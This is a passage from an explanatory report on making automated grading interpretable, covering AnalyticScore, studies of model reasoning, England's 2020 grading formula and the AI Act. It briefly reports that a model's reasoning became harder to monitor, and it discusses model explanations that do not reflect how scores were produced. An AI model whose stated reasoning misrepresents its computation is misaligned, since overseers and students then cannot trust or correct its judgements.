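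Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Both training methods started from the same model and used the same problems, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment, but it gives only a rough estimate of the loss. The researchers didn't tune every setting thoroughly, and they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

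The result also comes from one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, and from readers with little time. A teacher with ten minutes might be able to follow the longer solutions. Essays have no answer key, so nobody could train a verifier for essay grades in quite the same way.

The verifier's size also seemed to matter. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. When it had received only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that the verifier has to be weaker than the prover but still able to follow the mathematics.

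### Separating the solution from the explanation

In the original experiment, the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model work in whatever way was most accurate and training another to make the result readable. Kim and Lee did this with smaller models, training a solver only for correctness and then a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers.

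The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original method got only 22.3%. That loss is much larger than the one OpenAI found, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of it may come from giving the model no space to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, although the solutions looked shorter and more structured.

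Kim and Lee describe the translator as faithful because its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. A faithful explanation requires more than matching answers, since the translator could give a tidy argument unrelated to how the solver reached its answer. This may not matter in school mathematics, where a valid argument is enough to establish the answer. But a student who asks why an essay got a 3 wants to know what produced the score, and a separate model's argument for a 3 wouldn't show that.

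Roytburg and colleagues used another method to measure how useful a model's reasoning is to a weaker reader. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models with public weights, then gave two small models progressively longer portions and recorded when these models could answer correctly. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, came second to last for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. These results suggest that accuracy and legibility often diverge, but that a gain in one does not bring a fixed loss in the other. The study tested only how well small models could use the text, and people may need something different.

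### When the model needs its own writing

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that people can learn a lot from a model's written reasoning even if it doesn't perfectly match the computation inside the model. For example, someone looking for errors in a long calculation may need only the intermediate results.

The argument is strongest when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. A hint experiment is much less favourable to written reasoning, because the hint supplies an answer that the model can use without working anything out.

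Puduppully and colleagues tested how much small models need their written steps. They used artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can check the answer and whether each step uses the right quantities. They trained some models on solutions that belonged to different problems, so the steps these models wrote were useless. The models still solved nearly every problem that needed up to four operations, presumably by working out the answer internally. At 15 operations, they got about 20% right, compared with 98.8% for a model trained on proper solutions.

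Even necessary steps can be wrong. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in its training data, the properly trained model got 58.0% of the answers right. For 31.6% of those right answers, its written solution failed the program's check, and more than half of the failed solutions had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Some of the right answers were probably luck, since always answering zero would score about 15%. Another model, trained on solutions with the words shuffled in 10% of the sentences, was about as accurate as the properly trained one, although none of its own solutions passed the check.

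These models have only 124 million weights, and Puduppully and colleagues don't claim that an invalid solution proves the model's internal reasoning was bad. Their results show that a model can depend on its written steps even when they don't form a valid argument. A teacher should therefore check the steps, especially on problems harder than usual for the model, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound.

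Users also cannot assume that reasoning will remain as informative as it is now. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### Similar scores, different reasons

A model can usually score an essay without writing any reasoning, so any explanation it gives may have little connection with the score. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) looked at whether models that agree with people about scores also give similar reasons. Thirty American college students learning Chinese each replied to an email about climate change. Two certified raters and seven language models scored the replies from 0 to 6, and one of the raters wrote down reasons for the scores.

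The researchers measured agreement on scores with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. To compare the reasons, they used another model to turn each explanation into a list of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, $X$ and $Y$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{X \cdot Y}{\lVert X \rVert\, \lVert Y \rVert}$$

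Explanations with similar content should get values closer to 1.

| Model | Agreement with the rater's scores (QWK) | Emails given the same score | Similarity of reasons on those emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 19 of 30 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 18 of 30 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 15 of 30 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o's scores agreed with the rater's about as well as the second human rater's did (0.87). o1's scores agreed less, but its reasons were more similar to the rater's. A school that chose a model only for its agreement with human scores would pick GPT-4o, and its students might then get explanations that cover different strengths and weaknesses from those the human rater noticed.

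Hua and colleagues conclude that reasons are more alike when scores match, but most of their results suggest the opposite. For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the scores for an email differed by one point than when they were equal. The differences were often small, and one of the averages came from a single email.

The way they prepared the text may help explain this. They removed common words using a standard list that includes "not", which would make "coherent" and "not coherent" look the same. They also removed all Chinese characters, including any phrases an explanation quoted from the student's email. Comparing the remaining text could show that two explanations both discussed grammar, but not always whether they agreed about it. The study used only 30 emails and one person's reasons, so it gives stronger evidence that scores and reasons need separate checks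 than that any particular model gives better reasons.

A model's explanation could match a teacher's reasons without being faithful, because the model could still have based the score mainly on length. The human rater's explanation might not be faithful either. If the model's explanation for a low score is poor vocabulary, a teacher could test it by improving only the vocabulary and seeing whether the score rises. An explanation computed from a readable scoring formula is more directly connected to the score, because the same formula produces both.

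## Scoring students' short answers with a readable model

AnalyticScore is a readable formula for scoring answers of one to five sentences, which examiners mark mainly for correct content and reasoning. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) developed it at Stanford University and describe it in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments*. The formula adds up points for the statements that an answer contains, using numbers supplied by a language model. A student can therefore see which statements counted, and an examiner who disagrees about one can change it and recalculate the score.

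### Who needs the explanation

The Stanford team began with what people want from an explanation of a score. Students may want to challenge an exam result, and on a practice test they want to know what their answer lacked. Test developers need to know which kinds of evidence the scoring system detects reliably, and to find the faulty part when it treats one group of students differently. Teachers, administrators and policymakers base decisions on the scores, so they need evidence that the scoring follows the rubric, the written guide to what earns each mark.

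From these needs the team derived four principles:

1. Faithful: the explanation describes the computation that produced the score. Every group depends on this, because a false explanation is no use for an appeal, a repair or a policy.
2. Grounded: the features stand for things a person can point to in the answer. This tells students what they left out and lets developers and teachers compare the features with the rubric.
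3. Traceable: the computation is a series of defined steps, each with known inputs. Developers can find the step that went wrong, and the people who use the scores can check that the logic is sound.
4. Interchangeable: a person can do any step in the model's place, and the remaining steps then use the person's result. Students who appeal need this most, because it lets an examiner correct one mistake without marking the whole answer again.

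These principles rule out most of the explanations developers have offered for automated scores. A language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached the score. A chart of influential words doesn't show how the words combined to make a score, and an examiner can't correct one part of it and rerun the rest. Some systems measure how similar an answer is to a model answer, but a similarity of 0.71 doesn't correspond to any particular thing the student wrote.

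### From an answer to a score

AnalyticScore works in three phases:

1. A large language model, GPT-4.1, reads the question and about 1,000 student answers. It lists 15 short statements that are common in the answers and help to tell them apart. Each statement has to make a single claim.
2. A smaller language model compares each answer with each statement and chooses a label. The label is 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the statement, 1 if it paraphrases only the main parts, and 0 otherwise. An answer that merely implies the statement gets 0. The program repeats each request until one label has come up three times, which smooths out chance variation.
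3. Ordinal logistic regression, a standard method for predicting ordered categories, turns the labels into a score.

Human scores play no part until the third phase, where the regression learns three weights for every statement, one per label. For an answer $r$ and statements $c_1, \dots, c_k$ with labels $f(r, c_i)$, it adds the weights that apply and compares the sum with a series of thresholds $\theta$:

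$$\eta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{i,\,f(r,c_i)}, \qquad \text{score} = j \ \text{ if } \ \theta_j \le \eta < \theta_{j+1}$$

Suppose a question asks how pandas and koalas resemble each other and differ from pythons. In this invented example, the formula has only three statements and the possible scores are 0, 1 and 2:

| Statement | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas and koalas each eat mostly one plant | 2 | 1.2 |
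| Pythons eat many kinds of animal | 2 | 0.8 |
| Koalas are bears | 2 | −0.5 |

The weights add up to 1.5. The thresholds are 0.5 and 1.8, so the score is 1. But the student wrote that people wrongly call koalas bears, and the language model labeled this as a claim that koalas are bears. An examiner changes the third label to 0, which has a weight of 0. The sum rises to 2.0, above the upper threshold, so the score becomes 2. AnalyticScore can also make such changes automatically to show a student what score a different label would have produced.

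To learn the weights and thresholds, the regression lowers a loss on the answers that people have scored. For an answer with human score $s$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\theta_s - \eta}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{\eta - \theta_{s+1}}\right)$$

One term grows when the sum is too low for the score, and the other grows when the sum is too high. The lowest and highest scores each have only one threshold, so each has only one term.

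Only the differences between a statement's weights matter, because adding 1 to all three weights and 1 to every threshold would leave every score unchanged. In the example, −0.5 is a penalty because leaving the statement out has a weight of 0. The weights also reflect correlations in the training answers. If weaker students often write something true but irrelevant, it may get a negative weight, and a good student who writes it would lose points. This is the same kind of fault as the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, and a test developer who reads the weights can likewise find and remove it.

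The labels form a concept bottleneck. Unlike Steerling-8B, the scoring model has no unnamed concepts or residual, so a feature of the answer can change the score only by changing at least one label.

### Measuring agreement with examiners

Researchers usually judge automated scoring by its QWK with human scores, which compares the disagreement between two scorers with the disagreement expected by chance:

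$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one scorer gives $i$ and the other gives $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the expected share if each scorer's scores were shuffled at random among the answers.

Suppose an examiner and a model each score the same 100 answers from 0 to 3, and each gives every score 25 times. If their scores were unrelated, the squared difference between them would average 2.5. If the model is one point off on 20 answers, the average is 0.2 and QWK is $1 - 0.2/2.5 = 0.92$. If it is three points off on 20 answers, the average is 1.8 and QWK falls to 0.28, although 80% of the scores match in both cases.

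QWK measures agreement with human raters, who are an imperfect standard. Plasencia-Calaña notes in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) that raters often disagree about the same essay.

### How much accuracy the readable model gives up

The dataset, ASAP-SAS, is the largest public collection of short answers by schoolchildren. Its ten questions cover science and reading, and two people scored each answer on a scale with three or four possible scores. Kim and colleagues trained AnalyticScore and several opaque models on about 1,000 to 1,460 scored answers per question and tested them on another 295 to 599.

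The best opaque model had an average QWK of 0.78. It was a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion weights, which the team trained on the scored answers and gave the rubric. AnalyticScore averaged 0.72 when GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling, a gap of 0.06. On individual questions, the gap to whichever opaque model did best varied widely:

| Question | Subject | Two human raters | Best opaque model | AnalyticScore | Gap |
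|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Science | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Science | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Reading, informational | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 4 | Reading, informational | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 5 | Science | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 6 | Science | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 7 | Reading, literature | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 8 | Reading, literature | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
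| 9 | Reading, informational | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | Science | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The gaps in the table average 0.08 rather than 0.06 because the best opaque model can differ from question to question. Choosing the best one by its test score somewhat overstates the opaque models' advantage, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The Llama model with the rubric beat AnalyticScore on nine of the ten questions. If the two were equally likely to win each question, nine or more wins would happen only about 1% of the time.

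In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 3, a loss of 0.06 amounts to 15 more one-point errors per 100 answers. An examination board might accept that for a practice test but not for a university entrance exam. It would also want the figure for each question, since the loss was zero on question 2 and three times the average on question 4.

AnalyticScore's average gap to the best model was 0.04 in science, 0.08 in informational reading and 0.09 in literature. This may be because AnalyticScore gives no credit for implied statements. A correct science answer usually states a fact outright, while an answer about a story may show understanding indirectly. With so few questions in each subject, the differences could also be due to chance.

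The opaque models were not very accurate either. Two human raters agreed at 0.88 on average, well above both kinds of model. A common standard requires a machine's agreement with a person to be within 0.05 of the agreement between two people. The best opaque model meets that standard on questions 3, 4 and 9, and AnalyticScore meets it only on question 9. An examination board that applied the standard would have to reject both models for most of the questions.

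Kim and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to score answers directly, giving it the rubric and ten examples for each score. Its average QWK was 0.63, below AnalyticScore's. The comparison is uneven, because GPT-4.1 was given at most 40 scored answers per question, while AnalyticScore was trained on at least 1,000.

A comparison with NAM, an older and partly readable method, is more informative. NAM normally needs a handwritten list of key ideas, but the team gave it AnalyticScore's statements instead. NAM compared each answer with these statements using shared phrases and similarity scores, and it reached only 0.56. So most of AnalyticScore's advantage over NAM probably comes from using a language model to judge whether an answer makes a statement.

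The choice of language model mattered just as much. With Llama 3.1 as the labeller, AnalyticScore averaged 0.58. The average rose to 0.71 after Kim and colleagues trained Llama on about 10,000 pairs of answers and statements labelled by o4-mini, a stronger model. They trained Llama to save money, because every extra statement means more requests to a commercial model. Each answer needs at least 45 requests, three for each of the 15 statements, while an opaque classifier processes the answer only once.

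### The opaque step in the middle

Most of the accuracy therefore depends on the labels, and a language model chooses them in a way nobody can follow. The labelling prompt asks for a short explanation, but AnalyticScore discards it and doesn't treat it as the reason for the label. Only the steps after labelling are readable, so a critic could say that AnalyticScore has moved the opacity to an earlier step without removing it.

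Kim and colleagues reply that a person can do that step too. Anyone can read an answer and check whether it says that pythons eat many kinds of animal, without knowing how the model found the label. To dispute a holistic score of 1, however, a student has to argue about everything the score might have taken into account.

To check whether the model's labels match human ones, the team had seven people with doctoral-level training and teaching experience, including two team members, label pairs of an answer and a statement. Each person labelled 50 pairs in each of the three subjects. The retrained Llama model agreed with the majority label at a QWK of 0.90 in science, 0.72 in informational reading and 0.81 in literature. GPT-4.1-mini, which produced the AnalyticScore results in the table, did about as well in science and informational reading but reached only about 0.55 in literature.

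Fifty pairs per subject is a small sample. In literature, o4-mini's agreement with people was only about 0.53, while Llama, which was trained on o4-mini's labels, reached 0.81. A model can outperform the one that labeled its training data, but a few unusual pairs could also have produced most of that difference. The published 95% intervals are no wider than about 0.02, which is hard to believe with so few pairs.

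High overall agreement also hides poor performance on the label for partial matches. Most statements are absent from most answers, so a model can often agree with people just by recognising absence. The retrained Llama model had F1 scores above 0.9 on "not stated" in all three subjects, but between about 0.20 and 0.26 on the partial label. Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores to the category's ambiguity and rarity, but the label isn't rare in informational reading, where people gave it to about 19% of pairs, or nearly three of the 15 statements in a typical answer.

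These disagreements complicate the reply that a person can redo the labelling. The regression learned its weights from the model's labels, so the weights depend on how the model tends to label. In science, people labelled about 15% of pairs as direct paraphrases, while GPT-4.1-mini labelled only about 8% that way. If the weights for direct paraphrases are high because the model rarely uses that label, a person who uses it more often will produce higher scores. Students who appealed could then be graded more generously than everyone else. The Stanford team compared the labels but did not test how accurate the scores would be with human labels in place of the model's.

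Checking also takes time. The annotators spent 2.5 to 3.5 hours on 150 labels, or 60 to 84 seconds per label. At that speed, relabelling one answer for all 15 statements would take 15 to 21 minutes, though labelling the same answer repeatedly would probably be faster. An examination board could spend this long on appeals but not on every answer, since an examiner could read and score the whole answer in less time.

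Appeals alone will not reveal a systematic fault. The labels could carry information that their names don't suggest, as Steerling-8B's "sports" concept carried information about gender. For example, the language model might recognise a statement more readily when the grammar is good. Each mistake would then look like an isolated misreading, and grammar would never appear in the explanation. A developer could find the pattern by rewriting a set of answers with worse grammar but the same content, and counting how many labels changed.

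The list of statements can also omit correct ideas. The language model picks statements that many students make, so a correct but unusual idea may not be among the 15, and a student who has it gets no direct credit. An opaque model might make the same mistake, but with AnalyticScore the student can at least see that the idea is missing from the list, and the developer can add it and retrain the regression.

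*Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, 2025) used language models to score narrow aspects of essay writing, called subtraits. The automated subtrait scores correlated modestly with human subtrait scores. The human subtrait scores also correlated modestly with human scores for the broader traits they belong to, so even perfect subtrait scores might not explain the broader scores well.

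### The 2023 NAEP mathematics challenge

In spring 2023, two years before AnalyticScore, the US National Center for Education Statistics held a public competition to score answers to ten open-ended mathematics questions from NAEP, the national assessment of American schoolchildren. Over a dozen teams took part. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023), the winners closely matched human scoring on all but one question. The organisers also offered a separate award for interpretability, but Kim and colleagues report that no entry met the criteria.

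The three winning entries focused on accuracy, and none computed the score from statements that a student could check. A team at Vanderbilt University used a simple classifier to filter out many of the wrong answers and DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to score the rest. A team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst corrected the spelling, added what students had entered elsewhere in the question, and gave the combined text to another language model. Cengiz Zopluoglu of the University of Oregon tried 18 language models on each of the ten questions and also measured each answer's similarity to a reference answer.

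Hardly any teams used readable methods, so the competition is weak evidence of how accurate those methods could have been. All but one team used a language model, and the team that didn't failed to score a single question accurately enough. This supports the view that scoring open-ended answers requires a language model at some stage. AnalyticScore suggests that the model can do a narrower job than choosing the score, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested AnalyticScore on mathematics, where an answer may mix words with calculations.

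Some questions were hard to score with high QWK because nearly all the responses got the same score, not because the answers were hard to understand. On one question, 94% of the responses were wrong. If such a question has two possible scores and a model disagrees with the examiner on 5% of answers, split evenly between scores too high and too low, QWK is $1 - 0.05/0.113 \approx 0.56$. With half the answers right, the same error rate would give $1 - 0.05/0.5 = 0.90$. Each error lowers QWK more when nearly everyone gets the same score, because two scorers assigning scores at random in those proportions would rarely disagree.

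The organisers also compared the winning teams' errors across sex, ethnicity, disability support and English-learner status, and found no substantial differences. An earlier competition on reading had shown significant bias for or against English learners on some questions. Both checks needed only the scores, so an examination board can look for unequal treatment without reading the model. If it finds any, a readable model makes the cause easier to locate.

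For privacy reasons, none of the NAEP teams used ChatGPT or similar services. AnalyticScore would face the same restriction in its current form. The retrained Llama model can run on a school's own computers, but the team used OpenAI's models to write the statements and to produce the labels that Llama learned from. Both steps involved sending student answers to an outside company.

### Essays

Overall agreement is an even weaker guide to how a model scores essays, because an essay's many qualities tend to be correlated. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, presented in April 2026, compares scores from human raters and Alibaba's Qwen on 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The overall scores were highly consistent, but the researchers also estimated how much each of 16 text features contributed to them. Qwen gave more weight than the human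 raters to grammatical accuracy, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in high-scoring essays. The human raters tolerated minor errors and cared more about content and visual presentation.

A little algebra shows how scorers can agree so well with such different priorities. Suppose a person scores an essay as $0.3G + 0.7C$ and a model scores it as $0.7G + 0.3C$, where $G$ is grammar and $C$ is content, both measured on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If grammar and content have a correlation of $\rho$ across students, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

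$$\frac{0.42 + 0.58\rho}{0.58 + 0.42\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.8$, the agreement between the person's and the model's scores is about 0.97. But a student with strong ideas and weak grammar, say $C = 1$ and $G = -1$, gets 0.4 from the person and −0.4 from the model. Although such students have the most reason to complain, there are too few of them when $\rho$ is high to affect the overall agreement much.

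In Qwen's scores, advanced vocabulary could also make up for errors in grammar and spelling. A student who learned this could raise a score by swapping plain words for rare ones. However, the study estimated the weights for both Qwen and the human scorers from the scores they gave. The weights show which features go with a higher score, but not necessarily what either scorer responded to. With a readable formula, a developer could look up the weight on vocabulary and change it.

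Essays have no short list of facts that a good answer should contain, so a scoring model needs other features. In a 2025 system, a language model turns the rubric for each trait into questions and answers them for every essay. A simple regression then combines the answers with general measures of writing quality. On a widely used collection of essays, the system predicted trait scores for new topics better than any earlier method. There may have been little trade-off between accuracy and interpretability here because rubric questions carry over to new topics, while the patterns an opaque model learns from its training topics don't.

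*Through the Sentence Lens* (2026) makes predictions about individual sentences, on the grounds that existing explanations of essay scores are either counterintuitive or too complicated for a classroom. A teacher can quickly check a judgement about one sentence. But separate sentence scores would not reveal that an essay's good sentences are in a bad order.

Asking a language model for a score and its reasons is much easier than building any of these systems. Plasencia-Calaña compared GPT-4o-mini with models trained specifically to score essays and found that the trained models were more accurate. GPT-4o-mini gave richer explanations, but they may not reflect how it chose the scores.

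Kim, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning*, also found that ChatGPT was consistently worse at predicting writing quality than tree-based models that used statistics about the text, though it was good at classifying the opinion an essay expressed. They used 2,687 essays by children in grades 4 to 7 on whether schools should use iPads, and 1,800 by tenth-graders on censorship in libraries. The design of AnalyticScore fits this result, since the language model answers narrow questions about what a student wrote, and a model trained on human scores determines how much each answer counts.

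### Do explanations change what students think?

*The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems* (Conijn, Kahr and Snijders, 2023) found that neither of two kinds of explanation changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation, although a common argument for readable scoring is that students will trust it more. One explanation was a full description of how the system worked in general, and the other was a statement of how accurate it was. Both were designed after asking students what they needed. The grade had a large influence, especially how far it was from the grade the students had expected.

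*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, also presented in April 2026, reports a more encouraging result from a later experiment. Students trusted a language model's essay scores significantly more after learning how SHAP divides a score among the model's inputs. Trust was highest among students with moderate computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps a computer could follow. The two experiments involved different students and different explanations, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that explanations have no consistent effect on trust.

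Neither experiment tested the kind of explanation that AnalyticScore gives. Conijn and colleagues explained the system as a whole or reported its accuracy, and a student disappointed with a 3 can do little with either. AnalyticScore gives the student a list of labels for their own answer, any of which could be grounds for an appeal.

More trust is also a doubtful goal, because a good explanation should lower a student's trust when the score is wrong. Researchers could test whether explanations do this by including some wrong labels and counting how many the students find. In the koala example, the student would see "Koalas are bears" on the list, remember writing the opposite, and have good reason to trust the score less.

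## Grading systems in use and the right to an explanation

Researchers have tried AnalyticScore only on old exam answers, so it hasn't affected any student's grade. In August 2020, England used a readable formula to grade a national cohort and abandoned it within days. Massachusetts uses automated scoring for the essays in its state tests, and in 2025 about 1,400 of the scores were wrong.

### England's published formula

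In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. These included GCSEs, which students take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and universities use to choose applicants. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how Ofqual, the exam regulator, replaced them. For every student in every subject, schools submitted the grade the student would most likely have achieved and the student's rank among the school's entrants.

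The teachers' grades were generous. Awarding them would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest at A level, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their results. It therefore kept the rankings and worked out from past results how many of each grade a school should get:

1. Find the share of the school's recent students who got grade $k$ or better in the subject, $c_k$.
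2. Use a national table to predict the same share from exams that students took when they were younger. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of students in the top tenth for GCSE results got an A or better at A level, compared with 6.7% in the fifth tenth. Make one prediction for the school's recent students, $p_k$, and another for the current class, $q_k$.
3. Adjust the school's record by the difference between the two predictions.
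4. Hand out grades down the school's ranking until the shares match.

The adjusted share is

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

where $r$ is the proportion of students whose earlier exam results are on record, in whichever of the two groups has fewer of them.

Ofqual gives the example of a school where 74.2% of recent students got a C or better. The table predicted 62.6% for those students and 68.1% for the current class, which had done better in earlier exams. With $r$ at 0.89, the new share is $74.2 + 0.89 \times 5.5 \approx 79.1\%$, or 28 students in a class of 35. The student ranked 28th therefore gets a C and the one ranked 29th gets a D. Only 34 students can get an E or better, so the last student fails. Finally, the exam boards adjusted the grade boundaries so that the national totals matched the predictions, which could change the grades of students near a boundary.

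Ofqual compared 11 methods on past results before it chose this one. The formula and its two close variants were among the most accurate and the most consistent across different kinds of school, although one regression model did about as well. One of Ofqual's stated aims was a method that was easy to explain, and it did not have to give up accuracy to get one. When Ofqual tested the formula on 2019 results, more than 90% of students came within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking, provided that the schools' rankings were correct.

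### Why a readable rule seemed unfair

The formula lowered about 39% of A-level grades, according to news reports at the time. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. The two figures are compatible because a drop from a B to a C counts towards both, but a drop of one grade can still lose a student a university place.

Students could find out exactly why they had received a grade, and the reason had little to do with their own work. In the example, the last student fails because 4 of the school's previous 89 students failed. That student's own GCSE results matter only as part of a prediction for the whole class. The formula also does not adjust for improved teaching at a school, unless its new students arrive with better results.

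An email from a freedom-of-information request, published in Schools Week (John Dickens, 2021), had raised both objections before the results came out. Its writer warned that students would be judged on their schools' past attainment "and not on individual merit". Critics could be this precise because Ofqual had disclosed its plan to use schools' past results. The researchers who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data also spotted a fault by reading a rule, but they could decide not to use their model, while critics of the grading formula could only complain.

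The schools' rankings were harder to question. A student could check the arithmetic that gave 29th place a D, but the arithmetic did not show why the teachers had ranked someone else 28th. An examiner can check a disputed AnalyticScore label by reading one answer, whereas checking a rank means comparing the work of the whole class.

Ofqual's formula also gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and past entrants, because no statistical method can predict reliably for so few people. This was statistically sound, but the teachers' grades were generous, so students in small classes, which are more common in private schools, were likely to do better than equally able students in large ones.

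Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any demographic or economic group, but that finding is about averages. In A-level biology, the formula's predictions were less accurate for schools with weaker past results, although Ofqual says the errors did not favour or penalise those schools overall. A classmate's inflated grade does not help an excellent student whose own grade is too low.

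In an ordinary appeal, another examiner reviews the student's work. In 2020 there were no exam scripts to review, and Ofqual mainly offered disappointed students a chance to sit exams in the autumn. On 17 August, four days after the A-level results, the authorities abandoned the formula, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. This helped everyone whose grade the formula had lowered, but it also brought back the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. Students whose teachers had predicted cautiously gained the least.

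### A fault in Massachusetts

Massachusetts began looking into automated essay scoring in 2018. In the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), the commissioner argued that it would get results to families and schools sooner. The state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains the current process. People score thousands of essays, the system learns from those scores, and the department's contractor tests it on further essays. In grades 3 to 8, the computer scores the essays and a person also scores 10% of them. In grade 10, the computer and a person each score every essay.

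In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed scores that didn't fit the essays and told the principal and district leaders. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found two essays whose scores were off by one and two points. She gave a third essay, originally scored zero, six points out of seven. After the district alerted the state, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state also rechecked scores in randomly chosen batches. The state had resolved the problem by early August, before most families received full reports.

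The state counted about 1,400 wrong scores among 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, and described the cause only as a temporary "technical issue". It also said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures are inconsistent, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is almost ten per district.

It may seem odd that one teacher noticed the problem when people were already scoring a tenth of the essays. If the faulty scores were spread at random, the human scorers would have read about 140 of those essays. But overall agreement figures would hardly have changed. Suppose that all 1,400 scores were six points too low and that essay scores normally have a variance of 2.5, so that two unrelated scores differ by an average of 5 when squared. QWK would then fall by only

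$$\frac{0.0019 \times 6^2}{5} \approx 0.013$$

When the model gives an essay a zero and a human gives it a six, anyone who looks at that one essay can see the disagreement. A rule that sent every large disagreement to a third reader could have caught the fault without anyone knowing how the model worked.

A readable scoring model might have made the fault easier to trace. If each score came with a list of what had earned points, the teacher would have seen an empty list beside a full essay, and Cognia could have searched for other essays with the same mismatch. But the teacher spotted the problem from the essay and the score alone. A readable model would still give wrong scores if, for example, a software error cut off most of each essay before scoring. The state and its contractor could have told the public what the technical issue was without explaining how the model scores essays.

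### What re-marking corrects

Texas has much more experience with rescoring. Its education agency introduced an automated scoring engine for written answers in December 2023, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. Without the engine, the state would need four to five times as many human scorers and spend another $15 million to $20 million a year. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that schools asked for 64,489 rescores of reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before. Human scorers did all the rescoring, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores.

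People had given 42% of the scores that were later raised, and computers had given 58%. If people initially score about a quarter of the answers, their scores were over-represented among the corrections. This is a reason not to assume that human scores are correct when judging the computer's. It doesn't show that people are worse scorers than the engine, because they may get the harder answers, and schools choose which tests to send in.

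Rescoring mostly helps students whose schools ask for it. A district pays $50 for each requested rescore that changes nothing. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests and 34% received a higher score, so the fee on the rest would be about $168,000. Another district, North East, reviewed several students' scores and decided not to submit any. The state automatically rescores longer written answers for free when a student is one point short of the next performance level, but a student two points short has to rely on the school to request it.

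The student also gets a new score without learning the reason for the old one. As with AnalyticScore, reviewing appeals one at a time can miss a systematic fault. To find one, the state would have to re-mark a random sample of answers and look for what the wrongly scored ones have in common.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do, and it classes four educational uses as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Essay scoring falls under the second. A developer can exempt a system built for one of these uses by documenting that it poses no significant risk. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026), in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems*, object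 that developers have an interest in reaching that conclusion.

Three articles of the Act bear on explanation:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the school or exam board using it to interpret its output and use it properly.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and be able to override it.
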